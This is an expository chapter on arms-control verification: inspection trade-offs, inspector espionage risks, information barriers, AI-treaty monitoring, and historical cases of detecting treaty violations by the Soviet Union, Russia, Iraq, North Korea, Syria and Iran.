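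The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which makes the raw measurements and its own analysis available to all signatory states. The centre can report where and when an event happened and whether it looks more like an earthquake or an explosion. Each government then decides for itself whether another country has carried out a nuclear test. Under IAEA safeguards, by contrast, other governments see the agency's conclusions but usually not the confidential data behind them. Countries with few seismologists still depend on the centre's analysis, or on an ally's.

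The network can detect an underground explosion, but it may not be able to show that the explosion was nuclear if no radioactive material escapes. The treaty allows on-site inspections in such cases, but only after it enters into force, and at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve each one.

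## Choosing inspectors and limiting what they learn

A government that agrees to inspections also has to agree on who will carry them out, usually officials of a rival state or staff of an international body.

Inspectors from a rival country have a strong reason to search thoroughly, because their own country would suffer from any violation they missed. Their government also believes what they report, which helps when it has to persuade a sceptical parliament that a treaty is working. But these inspectors would also welcome information unrelated to the treaty, which is why the United States spent so much protecting its communications at Magna.

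More governments are likely to believe international staff, which may be one reason larger treaties use them more often. However, an international body has to recruit from its member states, and some of its staff may secretly work for one of them. Its largest contributors can pressure its leader. It may also lack expertise, since most countries have nobody who has handled a nuclear warhead.

### What inspectors see besides violations

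Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections create a problem even when a state does not intend to cheat, because inspectors also learn how to attack it. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also sees its defences and the condition of its other weapons. This helps explain why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons, even though they could save a great deal of money by doing so. Fear of cheating cannot fully explain it, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go everywhere.

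In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. A deal has to meet two requirements. The first, which they call the transparency requirement, is that detection must be likely enough to deter cheating. The second, the security requirement, is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal.

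A simplified example shows how the two can conflict. Suppose a government would gain 50 units from a new weapon, lose 1 unit for each year of secret work, and lose 10 units if the deal collapses. Each year of work has a 10 per cent chance of success. Before counting the risk of collapse, a year of cheating is worth 50 × 0.1 − 1 = 4 units on average. The deal collapses if the work succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the work fails and the monitors notice it. If they notice failed work with probability p, the expected loss from collapse is 10 × (0.1 + 0.9p), which equals the 4-unit gain when p is one third. For a weapon worth 80 units, p would have to be two thirds.

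Now suppose that any inspections with more than a 50 per cent chance of detection would also show the other side how to destroy the state's existing forces. The two states can still make a deal on the first weapon, with a chance of detection between a third and a half, but not on the second, even if both want one. The model implies that a deal would always be possible if inspections revealed only violations. That result depends on assumptions that real negotiators cannot count on, such as that each side knows what the other stands to gain and that inspections cost nothing.

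Coe and Vaynman find the same conflict in several historical cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because spies could easily see a battleship during the years it took to build. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and the powers never agreed to such limits. In the first round of the INF talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not safely accept them itself. The talks succeeded after negotiators settled for narrower access and a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of a permitted one.

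Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the Special Security Office, which had concealed the programmes and also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and what inspectors learned from a full search would have helped it. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

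These cases show that governments worried about exposure, but they cannot show how often that worry alone prevented a treaty. In a later book, Vaynman gives more weight to domestic politics and argues that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make adversaries more willing to sign.

### More recipients for each secret

If every party may send inspectors, the host has to consider what the most dangerous party could do with the information its inspectors gather. A single hostile new member can lead the host to reduce access for everyone, even though twenty harmless ones may add little risk.

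A state may want to hide its weaknesses even from allies. In the early 1930s the British Admiralty opposed inspections because they would have shown how far its stocks of war material had run down, which the minister in charge called the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack, and ministers feared that inspections would show France how little the promise was worth.

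An international inspectorate could in principle protect a state's secrets by seeing everything but reporting only whether the state complies. According to Coe and Vaynman, this works only if both sides trust the inspectorate to report any violation and keep everything else secret. The arrangement also puts many countries' secrets in one place.

The risk then depends largely on who can read the files. Suppose that an inspectorate has 200 inspectors and that each has a 0.5 per cent chance of secretly working for a government. A team of six has a 3 per cent chance of including at least one who does. If all 200 can read the team's report, the chance that at least one reader secretly works for a government is 63 per cent.

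The IAEA provided the inspectors for the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Coe and Vaynman note that the monitoring covered civilian nuclear plants closely but left out the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. They suggest that inspecting those bases could have given the United States information for choosing targets. If so, using third-party inspectors had not removed that risk.

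### Three inspections or seven

The test-ban talks of the early 1960s show how governments decide how much doubt to accept. Seismic stations could not always tell an underground explosion in the Soviet Union from an earthquake, so the United States and Britain wanted to visit the sites of some unexplained tremors. In December 1962, Kennedy wrote in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that the American request had fallen from between 12 and 20 visits a year to between eight and ten. By April the request was down to seven, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three visits a year.

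The two sides also disagreed about how many visits the American negotiator Arthur Dean had suggested. Soviet officials believed he had said two to four, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. The conversations had been informal and without an interpreter, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

Suppose that 70 tremors a year remained unexplained and one was a secret test. Three visits to randomly chosen sites would have a 4 per cent chance of reaching it, and seven would have a 10 per cent chance. If five were tests, three visits would have a 20 per cent chance of reaching at least one, and seven would have a 42 per cent chance. Inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors, but even seven visits could not come close to certainty. More visits would also give inspectors more opportunities to spy, and Khrushchev said that anything above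 three would amount to spying. Kennedy offered to accept reasonable security measures while inspectors travelled to a site.

Scientists could estimate the chance of missing a test, but they could not say how large a chance a government should accept. At one point in the talks, official US policy called for ten visits, while William Foster, head of the US arms control agency, thought six would be enough, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the File*. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a similar argument over whether a state could muffle an explosion by detonating it in a large underground cavity. Muffling was possible, but nobody knew how well it would work in practice. Opponents of a ban stressed that possibility, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught.

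In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections altogether, and the three governments agreed on the partial ban that left underground tests legal.

Since March 1962 the talks had formally involved a committee of 18 nations, eight of which belonged to neither alliance. The neutral countries suggested a quota covering several years, so that inspectors could make more visits in a year with many suspicious tremors and fewer in a quiet one. But the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union settled the final treaty among themselves in Moscow.

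If governments have to agree by consensus on a number of inspection visits, it must be at least as high as the most suspicious government demands and no higher than the most secretive one will accept. In 1963 those figures were seven and three. Adding governments cannot narrow such a gap and may widen it, because a newcomer might demand eight visits or accept only two.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 avoids the problem by replacing the fixed quota with a council vote on each request, which needs the support of at least 30 of the 51 members. The council would therefore have to judge how much doubt to accept in each case, and its members could consider their alliances as well as the evidence.

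### American antennas in a UN camera network

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission depended heavily on governments for experts and equipment. The United States used this dependence to spy on the Iraqi army, as *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.* (Gellman, 1999) reported in the Washington Post.

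UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes, but in March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside the relays to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders, and they placed some relays near important military links. The messages mostly concerned ordinary troops and had little to do with banned weapons.

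The sources were anonymous. Rolf Ekeus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. The White House acknowledged gathering intelligence but would not discuss whether it had done so without UNSCOM's knowledge, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. The US government had already confirmed a separate operation, which UNSCOM's leaders knew about, to intercept the radio messages that Iraqis used to hide things from inspectors. Iraq's complaint about spying therefore had some basis even if the antenna story was false.

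American officials told Gellman that they had considered the risk that the operation would discredit international arms control. They went ahead because they thought the stakes in Iraq were high and discovery was unlikely. The United States would receive all the intelligence, while every country that relied on international inspectors would share the damage if the operation were discovered. This imbalance gives any member of a large treaty a reason to take risks that the members as a group would reject.

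In March 1999 a UN panel recommended that UNSCOM use UN employees wherever possible instead of experts on loan from governments, according to Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. UN employees depend less on their home governments for promotion. But the most important people in this case were technicians with equipment that few countries could have supplied.

### Removing the head of an inspectorate

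During the test-ban talks, the Soviet Union refused to let one person run the proposed detection system and wanted a three-man body instead. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does have a single head, its director-general, and in 2002 the United States set out to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian diplomat who held the post.

The United States first asked the 41-member executive council to call for Bustani's resignation. Seventeen members agreed, five opposed and 18 abstained, so the motion fell short of the required two thirds. The United States then called a special session of all the parties, for which 113 of the 145 registered (OPCW, 2002). On 22 April they voted 48 to 7 for removal, with 43 abstentions. Only votes for or against counted towards the two-thirds majority, so the support of a third of the membership was enough to remove him (Brugger, 2002, *Chemical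 Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative*).

The American representative accused Bustani of overspending, damaging staff morale and failing to give the council reliable financial information. In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) also answered the charge that the United States was attacking the organisation's independence. He quoted a private letter that Bustani had sent to Washington less than three weeks earlier, offering to let the United States choose an American as deputy director-general if it dropped the special session.

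In the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session of the Conference* (2002), Bustani said that the real issue was equal treatment. He said that one member, which he did not name, had tried to obtain a copy of every inspection report. Those reports would have given that government access to secrets from every country the organisation had inspected. According to the Sun Journal, a former deputy of John Bolton, the US official who led the campaign against Bustani, later told reporters that Bolton wanted Bustani removed partly for trying to send chemical weapons inspectors to Iraq. Such inspections might have weakened the American case for war.

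In 2003 the ILO Administrative Tribunal, a court for the staff of international organisations, ruled the dismissal unlawful. *Judgment No. 2232* found that the stated reason, a lack of confidence, was extremely vague and that Bustani had been dismissed without proper procedure. It held that if member states could dismiss the head of an organisation whenever they liked, officials would be "vulnerable to pressures and to political change". The tribunal did not decide whether the complaints about management were true. Bustani did not ask for the job back, and the tribunal awarded lost pay and €50,000.

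Neither side showed that anyone had altered an inspection result. But the case shows that a large membership gives the head of an inspectorate limited protection, because most members would not take sides against a country that paid a large share of the budget. Later directors-general had reason to keep this in mind when an inspection displeased a major contributor.

### Names, nationalities and covers

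Treaties give a host several ways to limit these risks. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each state receives a list of inspectors and has 30 days to reject any of them. Once it learns of an inspection, it can no longer remove inspectors it has accepted, because it could otherwise use objections to delay the visit. States under IAEA safeguards can also refuse individual inspectors. This lets them keep out suspected spies, but also the inspectors most likely to find a violation. In September 2023 the IAEA complained that Iran had barred several of its most experienced inspectors.

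Inspectorates also put people of different nationalities on the same team, so an inspector who wants to collect information for a government has to do it in front of colleagues from other countries. Mixed teams cannot stop inspectors from remembering what they see, and they would not have helped with the antennas that Gellman described. Hosts therefore check equipment too, as Russian officials did before New START inspections.

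Managed access limits what both honest and dishonest inspectors can see. Besides covering equipment and switching off computers, a host can let inspectors choose a few areas at random, as UNIDIR and VERTIC describe. Suppose a building has 50 rooms and inspectors may enter ten chosen at random. If a banned activity takes up five rooms, they have a 69 per cent chance of entering at least one, while the other 40 rooms stay private. If it fits into one room, their chance is only 20 per cent.

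Chemical companies worried that inspections would expose trade secrets and disrupt production. UNIDIR and VERTIC found in 2003 that these fears had not come true. Companies could even advertise that they had passed. Governments can hold trial inspections to address such fears. Military hosts are harder to satisfy, and a cover that protects a legitimate secret can also hide a violation, so the host may have to provide other evidence, for example by letting inspectors measure the covered object.

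### A yes or no instead of a measurement

Measurements of a nuclear warhead can themselves be secret. Plutonium gives off gamma rays at particular energies, so a detailed reading can reveal the mixture of isotopes in the warhead and may give clues about the amount of material and its arrangement.

Inspectors from another nuclear power already know how to build a warhead, though the host may still want to hide the details of its own design. The same details could help a country without nuclear weapons build its first if its inspectors learned them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear powers from giving such help and other members from seeking it. Cliff and Keir therefore conclude that giving countries without nuclear weapons any role requires steps to keep such information from them. The British and Norwegian trials used an information barrier for this reason.

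The barrier is a sealed box between the detector and the inspectors. Before the visit, both sides agree on a test, such as whether the object contains plutonium with less than a certain share of one isotope. A simple computer in the box compares the reading with this limit, turns on a green or red light, and erases the reading.

Both sides must trust the box. The host may fear that the box secretly stores the readings, while the inspectors may fear that the host can make the light turn green. One solution is for the host to supply several identical boxes, from which the inspectors pick one at random to use and another to take apart. The inspectors will probably discover the tampering if the host has rigged every box, and will probably not use the rigged box if there is only one.

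A barrier is particularly useful in a large treaty because the inspectorate can share a green light with 190 governments without revealing any more about the warhead's design than if it shared the result with one. But a series of answers can reveal a great deal. If inspectors could change the weight limit each time, they could use ten yes-or-no questions to find a weight between zero and 10 kilograms to within about 10 grams. The parties therefore have to fix the questions in advance and restrict how often anyone can ask them.

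### Better analysis and unwanted inference

Daley argues that AI makes this kind of leak harder to control. In Daley's example, the United States and China agree to declare large AI training runs. Each report on how a group of chips was used might reveal little, but an analyst who combined many reports with power consumption, satellite pictures and hiring records might work out a laboratory's schedule or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers. The other side can also keep the reports and study them later with better tools, so the host has to guess what those tools might find.

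According to Daley, this can set off a loop. A host that fears such inferences provides less information, which leaves the other side less certain that the host is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which require more access and make the host more afraid of spying. A better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

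But better analysis may make the host safer if it lets a monitor detect the same violation with less access. Coe and Vaynman, for example, credit better satellites with making SALT I possible without inspectors. The host is in danger when better analysis reveals much more about its other secrets than about violations. Daley does not measure which effect is larger, and the answer probably varies with the kind of data.

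Daley suggests three ways to slow the loop. The first is to design each source of information so that the host can check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Designers would test how much someone could learn by asking repeated questions or combining the answers with other data. They would also limit how long the monitors could keep the data, leaving less for future tools to analyse. But Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown such a system would work against a determined state, and it could not restrict what intelligence services learn elsewhere.

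Another suggestion is to have a trusted panel test possible ways of cheating and publish how well each one works, but not how to carry it out. This would make it harder for opponents to present every imaginable trick as proof that verification is impossible.

Finally, states could test methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for the nuclear test ban, though Daley thinks AI would require much shorter rounds of testing. If many countries took part, governments with few specialists could see what a method can detect and what else it reveals. But every additional participant would also learn something about how to evade the method.

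## Detecting cheating and getting the finding accepted

Catching a state that cheats takes four steps. Somebody notices a signal, such as an unexplained building in a satellite picture, and somebody investigates it. Other governments then have to accept a finding that the state broke its obligations, and after that they have to respond. The process tends to stall at different steps in two-party treaties than in treaties with many parties.

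### Two accusations between rivals

In mid-1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, because a radar deep inside the country could also help guide interceptors. This one stood hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. The United States raised the issue in the Standing Consultative Commission that autumn and publicly accused the Soviet Union in January 1984.

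The pictures showed where the radar was and which way it faced, but not what it was for. The Soviet Union said it would track satellites, which the treaty allowed. American inspectors had no right to visit, although the Soviets let a few members of Congress tour the unfinished building in 1987. The United States made clear that it would not sign START while the radar stood. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, promised to dismantle the radar and told the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

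Russia's 9M729 missile was harder to identify because a photograph does not show how far a missile can fly. According to American intelligence, Russia tested it to a long range from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then to a short range from a mobile launcher. Each test could pass as legal, but together they helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

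The tests began around 2008, and American officials recognised the problem by about the end of 2011. They raised it with Russia in 2013 and made the charge public in July 2014. Inspectors could not help because the treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001.

To protect its sources, the United States published little of its evidence, and it did not publicly use the missile's Russian name until late 2017. Russia eventually acknowledged the missile but said it could fly only 480 kilometres, just under the treaty's limit. Russia also accused the United States of putting forbidden launchers in Romania. NATO formally backed the American charge in December 2018, and the treaty ended the following August.

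In both disputes, national intelligence found the violation, but no neutral body could confirm it. Both sides would accept the finding only if the accused state admitted the violation. The Soviet Union did so in 1989, when it badly wanted better relations and further treaties. Russia had less to gain from an admission in 2018.

### What inspectors added in Iraq, North Korea and Syria

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and checked the declared reactor fuel. In other buildings at the same site, Iraqi scientists were developing calutrons, large machines that use magnets to enrich uranium. Iraq had been secretly working on enrichment for about nine years when it lost the Gulf War.

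The IAEA's lead came from outside the agency in 1991, when an Iraqi engineer who had fled to American forces described the calutrons and American satellites helped locate them. On 28 June inspectors caught up with trucks carrying the equipment away from a military base and photographed them while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme about a week later, and the IAEA's Board found Iraq in violation in July. In September inspectors seized documents showing that Iraq had also been designing a bomb.

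Inspectors with far greater powers than the IAEA normally has searched Iraq for four years without discovering that it had planned in 1990 to make a bomb from reactor fuel under safeguards. Iraq admitted the plan in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

In North Korea, the inspectors found the first clear contradiction themselves. The country declared in May 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all of it in 1990. Inspectors took samples, and laboratories measured the americium in them. One type of plutonium slowly turns into americium. Separation removes the americium that has already formed, so the amount present afterwards shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The measurements indicated at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. North Korea could therefore have had more plutonium than it declared, but the inspectors could not tell from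 the samples how much more.

American satellite pictures then showed two places where North Korea appeared to have hidden nuclear waste that might have settled the amount. The IAEA asked for a special inspection in February 1993, and the United States let the agency show the pictures to its Board behind closed doors. North Korea refused the inspection and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In April, less than a year after the declaration, the Board found North Korea in violation and reported it to the Security Council.

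With China abstaining, the Council only called on North Korea to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 to 2002, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had done their part quickly, and the failure was mainly in the response to their finding.

In Syria, by contrast, the response came before the investigation. By the spring of 2007, Israel had photographs of what looked like a reactor of North Korean design inside a building in the eastern desert. Israel shared them with the United States, but neither government told the IAEA before Israel bombed the building in September. The United States gave the agency its information only in April 2008.

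When inspectors reached the site in June, Syria had cleared the rubble and put up another building. They still found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli bombs, which the agency thought unlikely. Syria refused further visits, and the agency did not conclude until May 2011 that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. The Board found Syria in violation by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, about four years after Israel obtained the photographs. Russia and China voted against, and the Security Council took no action.

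### Iran from 2002 to late 2026

In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group publicly named secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. Western intelligence services may already have known about Natanz, but the announcement made it hard to ignore. Inspectors entered Natanz in February 2003 and found an enrichment plant under construction. Dust samples contained highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared.

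Iran said the particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. The agency obtained similar parts from Pakistan for comparison, and the results largely supported this explanation over the more alarming possibility that Iran had produced the particles itself. Starting from the address the dissidents had supplied, the inspectors established what Iran had been doing there. By November 2003 they had documented 18 years of undeclared nuclear work.

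The Board still waited until September 2005 to find Iran in violation, partly because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Tehran. It approved the finding by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. In February 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council, this time with Russia and China in favour. The Council imposed sanctions unanimously that December.

The 2015 agreement eased the dispute for a few years, until the United States left it in 2018 and Iran began exceeding its limits. On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in violation, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined later that month. Iran accused the agency of giving the attackers a pretext.

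Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. According to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the agency last put Iran's near-weapons-grade stockpile at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That contains up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities. By November 2026, inspectors had missed about 17 of the monthly checks that such material requires. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

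The United States and Israel began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, hitting nuclear sites among other targets (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). In the quarter before the Board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). At that meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said no technical obstacle kept inspectors out.

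Iran says it will resume full inspections when conditions allow, but that it cannot discuss them while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iranian state media, reports the ambassador's argument that blaming Iran for the gap in inspections reverses cause and effect. An inspector's report could help an attacker find the surviving uranium. But a government that wanted to move the uranium somewhere secret would also have reason to refuse inspections, and outsiders cannot tell the two motives apart.

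### Why inspectorates need tips, and how they test them

An inspectorate has no spies of its own, so the IAEA relies partly on what national intelligence agencies choose to tell it when it looks for undeclared sites (Baker, 2023, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*). Acton (2014) argues in *International Verification and Intelligence* that this sharing carries risks for both sides but is critical to effective verification.

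Governments often withhold evidence of cheating to protect their sources. If the United States reveals a photograph, for example, the target may work out which satellite or agent supplied it. Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that an international body can ease this problem by keeping secrets well, because governments can then tell it what they would never publish. Using data on intelligence disclosures and all known cases of states seeking nuclear weapons, they found that after the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, its members shared more and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained wider inspection powers during the 1990s, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to better secrecy.

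Tips can affect an inspectorate's independence even when they are true. A government with good intelligence chooses which countries to report and when, and it is unlikely to report an ally. The inspectorate might investigate every tip fairly and still end up investigating mostly the enemies of its best-informed members. This problem hardly arises in a two-party treaty, where nobody expects the accuser to be neutral.

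Secrecy also makes it harder for the accused to reply. From 2005 the IAEA questioned Iran about documents, most of them from other governments, that described work on a warhead. Some of those governments would not let the agency give Iran copies. Iran called the documents forgeries and complained that it could not answer evidence it had not been allowed to examine.

Inspectors therefore treat a tip as a reason to look, not as proof. They check whether it fits what they already know about the state and whether a second source supports it. Then they ask the state for an explanation and, if they can, visit the site and take samples. For a 2011 report on Iran's suspected weapons work, the IAEA used information from more than ten member states as well as its own. Several sources are better than one, although two governments may be repeating the same informant.

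Sometimes a tip quickly proves false. In February 2003 the United States gave the IAEA copies of letters about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. The agency's experts compared them with genuine letters and public records and found several errors, including the signature of a minister who had left office years before. On 7 March the agency's head told the Security Council that the documents were forged. American and British intelligence agencies, which had far more money and staff, had not publicly corrected the claim.

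### The inspection that no state has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that state, declared or not. The executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority, or 31 of its 41 members. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members support it. Under the nuclear test ban, by contrast, a state would have to win a vote to get an inspection.

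No state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay, but neither accuser had asked for an inspection. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) lists political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return as reasons for not requesting one.

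A challenge inspection could also publicly fail to find a violation. It lasts at most 84 hours, and Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find evidence as clear as filled shells. If they found nothing, the accused state could claim innocence. UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that a violator may use verification to obtain a "clean bill of health". The accuser would have revealed what it knew and made its next accusation harder to believe.

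Practical problems add to the risk. The scenario at Tucker's workshop involved an inspection of a 700-acre chemical complex that needed 30 inspectors, while earlier trial inspections had used about ten. The organisation had no fund set aside for most of the cost, so it would have had to cut routine inspections. The two airlines flying to the country had only ten free seats each per flight. An organisation could solve these problems with money and planning, but it has little reason to prepare for inspections that nobody requests.

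Syria provides the best evidence that fear of losing a vote is not the main obstacle. In 2013 it joined the convention under threat of American strikes, and the council ordered inspectors to visit any site that a member identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme. The council could not block a visit, though the director-general could decline an unwarranted request. No state used this power to request visits either (Trapp 2019, *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

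The organisation instead sent a fact-finding mission and a team to check Syria's declaration, both with the Syrian government's consent. This got inspectors into the country without a formal accusation. But the members had never agreed on rules for these missions, including a standard of proof. Trapp thinks this left the missions' conclusions open to attack by governments that disliked them. Trapp also thinks members feared that a badly handled challenge inspection would discredit the procedure.

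The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack on the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have asked for an inspection first. One target was a research centre where inspectors had found no violation the previous year. An inspection might have strengthened or weakened the case for bombing it, but Syria could also have delayed the team or moved material before it arrived.

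Other governments use quieter methods, such as private talks and technical help. Trapp judges that these have worked reasonably well for the many compliance problems under the convention that concern late paperwork or missing laws. These methods are less suited to a state that is deliberately hiding a weapon.

Routine inspections cannot fill the gap. According to Tucker's *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, 10 to 15 per cent of the 5,225 ordinary organic chemical plants that members had declared by November 2006 could have switched to making warfare agents or their ingredients. That is roughly 520 to 780 plants. To protect trade secrets, a host could also insist that inspectors test samples only for chemicals on the treaty's lists, so a violator could avoid detection by making an unlisted one. Most Novichok nerve agents were unlisted at that time. The Arms Control Association (2021) urged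 members to set a precedent by using challenge inspections, which none had yet done.

### Votes, patrons and wider belief

Governments usually decide whether a state has violated a treaty, even when the evidence comes from scientists. In Syria's case, a joint team from the UN and the chemical weapons organisation blamed government forces for several attacks. Russia then vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. The chemical weapons organisation's executive council could not agree on either of two drafts, one backed by the United States that blamed Syria for a 2017 attack, and one from Russia and Iran that questioned the investigation.

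In June 2018 the members got around the deadlock by calling a special meeting of all parties, where no state has a veto. They voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Trapp notes that 152 states attended, so 46 did not vote for or against. *The CWC at 25* treats Syria's repeated attacks as the point when the organisation moved from verifying that weapons were destroyed towards identifying who used them.

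The new investigators also blamed the Syrian air force, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. The suspension did not make the government reveal its remaining weapons, which began to emerge after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The organisation restored Syria's rights in July 2026, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). By September it had confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, as Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported.

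Even when a government cooperates, the work depends on a few large contributors. In November 2026 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, mostly because the United States had not paid its dues. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the organisation might have to pause the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria.

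Friendly governments can also soften a finding before any vote. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but did not formally find a violation. It had good reasons for leniency, since the amount was far too small for a bomb and South Korea cooperated. Iran nevertheless cited the case as proof that the Board treated America's allies more gently.

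An international finding can persuade governments that would dismiss an accusation from a rival. Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran in 2006 after more than three years of inspections. They probably would not have done so on American intelligence alone. When the United States presented its own evidence against Iraq to the Security Council in February 2003, most members were unconvinced, and the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. Searches after the invasion confirmed the agency's finding.

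Belief did not stop the invasion, however, just as the finding against Syria in 2011 did not produce sanctions. An inspectorate makes it easier for willing governments to act together, but it cannot force a veto-holding power to act or stop one that has already decided to act. In the 9M729 dispute, where there was no inspectorate, the United States needed more than four years after its public charge to get formal support from its own allies, and governments outside NATO had no independent report to consult.

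### The record, and what is missing from it

The delay in this table starts at the first lead. It ends at the first formal public charge in the bilateral cases and at the first formal finding by an international body in the others. It excludes the time the violation went unnoticed, about nine years for Iraq's enrichment work.

| Case | First lead | Delay | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | US satellites, 1983 | About 6 months | Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and dismantled the radar |
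| 9M729 missile | US intelligence, by about 2011 | About 2½ years | Russia denied the violation; treaty ended in 2019 |
| Iraq's nuclear programme | Defector and US intelligence, 1991 | About 2 months | Inspectors dismantled the programme after Iraq's defeat |
| North Korea's plutonium | IAEA samples, 1992 | Less than a year | Freeze from 1994 to 2002; bomb test in 2006 |
| Syria's reactor | Israeli intelligence, by 2007 | About 4 years | Israel destroyed it; no action by the Security Council |
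| Iran's enrichment | Dissidents' public statement, 2002 | About 3 years | Sanctions, a deal in 2015, military strikes and lost access |
| Syria's chemical attacks after joining the convention | Reports from the war, 2014 | About 2 years | Voting rights suspended in 2021; weapons found after the government fell |

Inspectors supplied the first lead in only one of the seven cases, but this does not show that they are useless at detection, because a state that expects inspectors at its declared plants has good reason to cheat elsewhere. The delays also cannot be compared fairly between the two kinds of treaty. An American president can make an accusation alone, while an international finding requires evidence that a board of many governments will accept. The Iraqi finding came quickly only because Iraq had just lost a war.

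Baker judges nuclear verification more favourably. The strongest system in each of three groups (safeguards with the Additional Protocol, the later treaties between Washington and Moscow, and the test-ban network) has had no known major failure and caught the few serious violations known to have been attempted. Weaker safeguards missed secret facilities several times. The table can include only known violations, so it would look the same whether states had cheated seven times and been caught every time or cheated 14 times and been caught in seven.

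The known cases are not a random sample either. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* that governments which enforce the rules publicise violations selectively, because news of widespread cheating can make other states feel threatened and can further weaken the rules. Both bilateral cases in the table are American charges against Moscow. Moscow also made charges, for example about American radars in Greenland and Britain, but these led to no admission and are much less well known. The multilateral cases are famous ones that ended in a crisis, so they leave out suspicions that inspectors quietly cleared up.

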